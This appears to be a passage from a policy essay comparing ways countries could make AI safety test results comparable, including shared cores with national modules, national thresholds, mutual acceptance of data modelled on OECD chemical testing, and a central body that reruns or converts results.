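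Pistillo suggests that standards bodies list "precursory capabilities", the skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model can't exploit an unknown security flaw without first finding one, so testers could measure how well it finds them. This would give institutes something more definite to test, but a model could still become dangerous through skills nobody had listed.

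The trilemma is therefore weak for tests of universal dangers, but for tests that depend on law, language or values it is about as strong as in economic statistics. Governments that want both kinds of test can combine them in several ways, each with a different drawback.

### A common core with national modules

In one design, every country runs the same core tests for shared dangers and adds a module of its own. The core might cover hacking and biological weapons. Kenya's module could test for mobile payment fraud in Swahili, and Canada's could cover Canadian copyright law. Core scores would be comparable across countries, but a 70 on Kenya's module would not mean the same thing as a 70 on Canada's.

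Parts of this design already exist. The safety benchmark *AILuminate* (2025), from MLCommons, is meant to enable an international standard for one set of hazards, as a common basis for minimum safety requirements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the modular idea to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It proposes templates with components that developers can switch on and adapt for each jurisdiction.

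Statisticians have used similar arrangements with some success. EU countries report the harmonized price index and can keep a national one for adjusting pensions, and Ireland publishes GNI\* alongside GDP. In both cases, the national figure has its own name, so nobody has to combine it with the common one.

Combining the two scores would give governments a new way to game the result. Suppose Model A scores 96 on the core and 70 on a country's local module, while Model B scores 90 and 88. Higher scores mean safer models. If the module has weight *w*, the overall score is:

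overall score = (1 − *w*) · core + *w* · local

Model A therefore scores 96 − 26*w* and Model B scores 90 − 2*w*. They tie when *w* is 6/24, or 0.25.

| Weight of the local module | Model A | Model B | Safer model by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.4 | 89.8 | A |
| 0.25 | 89.5 | 89.5 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 83.0 | 89.0 | B |

A government can make either model win by choosing the weight given to the national tests, without changing any test result. If it favours Model A, it can choose a weight of 0.1 and reasonably argue that the common core covers the worst dangers. If it favours Model B, it can choose 0.5 and argue, just as reasonably, that both parts matter equally.

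An international rule could fix the weight of local tests at, say, 0.25, but a country where few people speak English may have good reason to weight them more heavily. Small errors in the scores can also change the weight at which the two models tie. If Model A's local score were 75 instead of 70, it would stay ahead up to a weight of about 0.32.

Institutes should therefore publish the two scores separately. Readers can then see that Model A is somewhat safer on shared dangers and much less safe on local ones, which an overall score of 89.5 would not show. A government that needs a single verdict can set a minimum for each part, but it should do so before it sees the results, because the choice of minimums can also determine which model passes. For example, only Model B passes if both minimums are 85, but only Model A passes if they are 95 for the core and 65 for the module.

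### Common procedures with national thresholds

Countries could instead agree on the whole test and let each government decide which results it will tolerate. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attempts on a common hacking test. A country whose hospitals run old software might set its limit at 20% and restrict the model, while one with newer systems might set its limit at 40% and allow it.

Public debt is a precedent for interpreting the same number differently in different countries. DeRock and Mügge point out that debt of 60% of GDP can be more worrying in a country that borrows short-term from foreigners in foreign currency than debt of more than 200% is in Japan, where the government owes it to domestic creditors. A single global debt limit would not reflect this difference.

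When each country sets its own threshold on a common test, scores stay comparable, but the same score can pass in one country and fail in another. National thresholds also adapt the test to local conditions only partly, because changing a threshold can't reveal a type of fraud that the questions leave out. They do make one kind of gaming harder to hide, since a government that wants to approve a model that would otherwise fail has to loosen its threshold in public, which is more visible than changing a prompt.

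Governments are still far from using common procedures in this way. Global Trade Alert, which compares national AI rules, found that even countries with the same requirement, including for testing, differ in the details. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings. In most of these places, nothing would happen automatically if a model crossed a national threshold.

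One country's threshold can also affect other countries. If a government with a lenient threshold lets a developer publish a model's weights, people in a stricter country can download them, which undermines that country's threshold. With closed models, a strict threshold in a large market could affect users elsewhere if developers make the same changes everywhere.

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how likely this is. One argument is that companies can sell the same model in every country and change only the paperwork. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so adapting it for each market would cost more than following the code everywhere. The second argument seems stronger for dangerous abilities, where safety may require changes to the model, but it applies only to companies that follow the code.

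### Strict rules among similar countries

A small group of countries could agree on exact tasks, prompts and scoring rules without waiting for everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that this might start with several institutes agreeing on the steps for testing a particular danger. If their governments then write those steps into national rules, the steps become a standard. Institutes could also specialize, with one studying biology and another studying how models work internally.

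Developers have a reason to support this, since they don't want to arrange access in many different ways or go through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. A smaller group is also less likely to leak secret questions. If each member has a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 6% with three members and 18% with ten.

In *Cooperation á la carte is the way forward for EU AI regulation* (2021), Mügge argues that the EU should support global standards where they match its goals. Elsewhere, it could write standards with a few partners, recognize foreign rules that are equally strict, or act alone. He bases the choice on how much the EU depends on other countries, which varies by subject. For example, the EU can test self-driving cars by its own rules, but it can't control the spread of automated weapons without other major powers.

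Countries could therefore form different groups for different tests. Those with similar copyright laws could share a copyright test even if they don't trust each other with military secrets. Countries that share a hacking test with secret questions need to trust each other, but it hardly matters whether their laws on copyright or speech are similar.

A small group of advanced institutes puts countries outside it at a disadvantage. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) says a good process for setting AI standards should keep up with the technology, include enough technical experts, and have the support of all relevant countries. Such a group will probably do well on the first two and badly on the third.

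Schwab and colleagues report that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its treaty on AI, but none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the relevant committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

The EU's experience with statistics is encouraging but hard to copy. *Statistical challenges and opportunities in times of geoeconomic fragmentation*, a speech from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, describes how European central banks and statistical offices work together to explain and reduce mismatches in their figures. European law supports this work, so other regions can't easily adopt it. EU deficit reporting is also a warning, because governments gamed the figures despite sharing detailed rules and having fairly similar economies.

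### Accepting each other's results

Chemical regulators have had a system for accepting test data from other countries since 1981. Suppose a company tests a new pesticide in Germany and wants to sell it in Japan. If the laboratory used the shared test methods and followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for carrying out and recording studies, Japan has to accept the data, though it doesn't have to approve the pesticide.

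The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes the three legal acts behind the system. The 1981 act requires members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, to accept each other's data. The 1989 act requires them to monitor their laboratories. According to the Government of Canada, this act also limits the duty to accept data to countries with a monitoring authority. The 1997 act allows other countries to join, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand are now full participants.

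OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* requires countries to accept the data only "for assessment purposes", and each country still decides how much risk to tolerate. The tests are therefore common and strict, and local conditions affect only what each country decides to do with the results. This suits chemicals because a substance has much the same effect on laboratory animals everywhere, even though farmers in one country may use far more of it than farmers in another. Hacking and biology tests of AI models are similar in this respect.

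The OECD estimates that its work on chemicals saves governments and companies about 309 million euros a year after costs. Around two thirds of the gross savings come from pesticide tests that companies don't have to repeat. Testing one new active ingredient costs about 21.5 million euros, and the OECD thinks a second country would otherwise reject 35% of the data. If the cost is spread evenly across the data, that would add roughly 7.5 million euros for each country with its own methods. The estimate relies partly on surveys of companies that benefit from the system, so it may be too high. But the programme costs about 8 million euros a year, so even a large error would leave a substantial gain.

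*Over 35 years of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in Germany* (2026), from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), traces the laboratory rules to serious flaws and some fraud in US safety tests in the 1970s. Germany's monitoring programme has carried out almost 2,000 inspections since it began in 1990. Inspectors from other countries evaluate each national programme every ten years. If a country refuses a valid foreign study, the company can report the refusal to the OECD.

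Even so, a regulator who accepts foreign data depends on foreign inspectors. BfR's *Animal welfare provisions and Good Laboratory Practice* (2020) describes media reports that a German laboratory, LPT, had manipulated study results. Some of LPT's studies concerned the weedkiller glyphosate, which a group of EU regulators was assessing. The group said it would reject LPT's studies if there was proof of fraud or serious doubt about the laboratory's procedures, according to *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020), a notice from Ctgb, the Dutch pesticide authority. At that point there was only a suspicion. A German state authority was responsible for reviewing it, and regulators in other countries had to wait for its findings.

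Several proposals for AI go further than the chemical system. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) suggests agreements under which an AI system certified in one region could operate in another if it met shared minimum requirements. Countries would then accept foreign certification decisions as well as foreign data. That would save more work, but developers could seek certification wherever the rules were easiest. Mügge's condition, that the rules be equally strict, would prevent this if governments could agree on how to compare them.

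Some of the necessary institutions exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their national accreditation body, which approves laboratories and certifiers, has joined an international recognition arrangement. Membership helps other countries trust that a laboratory is well run, but it provides little evidence of whether the laboratory can get a model to show its full hacking ability.

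AI institutes would also need more detailed test methods than the Network has written. Otherwise, governments that agreed to accept each other's results would have to rely on scores that aren't comparable. Inspectors would have to check testers' logs and how well the testers elicit a model's abilities, much as chemical inspectors check laboratory records.

The chemical system's slow pace would be another problem. A pesticide's active ingredient doesn't change after the test, while a developer can update a model the following week. Countries would have to limit acceptance to one version of a model and agree on which changes require a new test. Ten years between evaluations would also be too long. The OECD expects agreement on new methods to take longer as issues grow more complex and more parties join.

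### A central body that reruns or converts results

An international body could rerun the tests itself, which would make results comparable without relying on national testers. But it would probably leave out many local tests, since it could hardly employ experts in every language and legal system. It would also need the kind of access to models that the EU's AI Office can demand but most governments can't.

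The body wouldn't have to repeat every test. Suppose a developer has falsified five results, and each result has an independent 10% chance of being selected for a rerun. The chance of selecting at least one false result is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The rerun might not expose it, but the risk could still discourage a developer with a reputation to lose.

Converting national results would be cheaper. If institutes sent the body the outcome of every test attempt, it could apply the same scoring rule to every country's results, much as the ILO calculates unemployment rates from national survey answers.

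Differences in prompts are harder to remove because the same change of prompt can affect models differently. In the Network's hacking exercise, Model E scored 67.5% with the standard prompt and 62.0% with another one, while Model F scored 56.5% and 55.6%. If a central body used Model E's results to add 5.5 points to every score from the second prompt, Model F's score would rise to 61.1%, which is 4.6 points above its score with the standard prompt. The body could improve its estimate by testing more models, but it would still have to assume that a new model responds to prompts like the old ones.

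The World Bank's poverty line shows that a conversion can make figures comparable without making them very meaningful. The line is an average of the lowest national poverty lines, and DeRock and Mügge cite criticism that it is conceptually incoherent because those national lines measure different things. But they accept that global development goals would have no fixed target without an international line.

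A central body would also take discretion away from national institutes, because its staff would choose the corrections. In 2017 the UN General Assembly urged international organizations to publish the methods they use to make national data comparable, and to consult countries before publishing estimates that fill gaps in the data. An AI body could do the same, and also publish each national result next to its converted score. An institute that disagreed with a score could then show which correction it thought was wrong.
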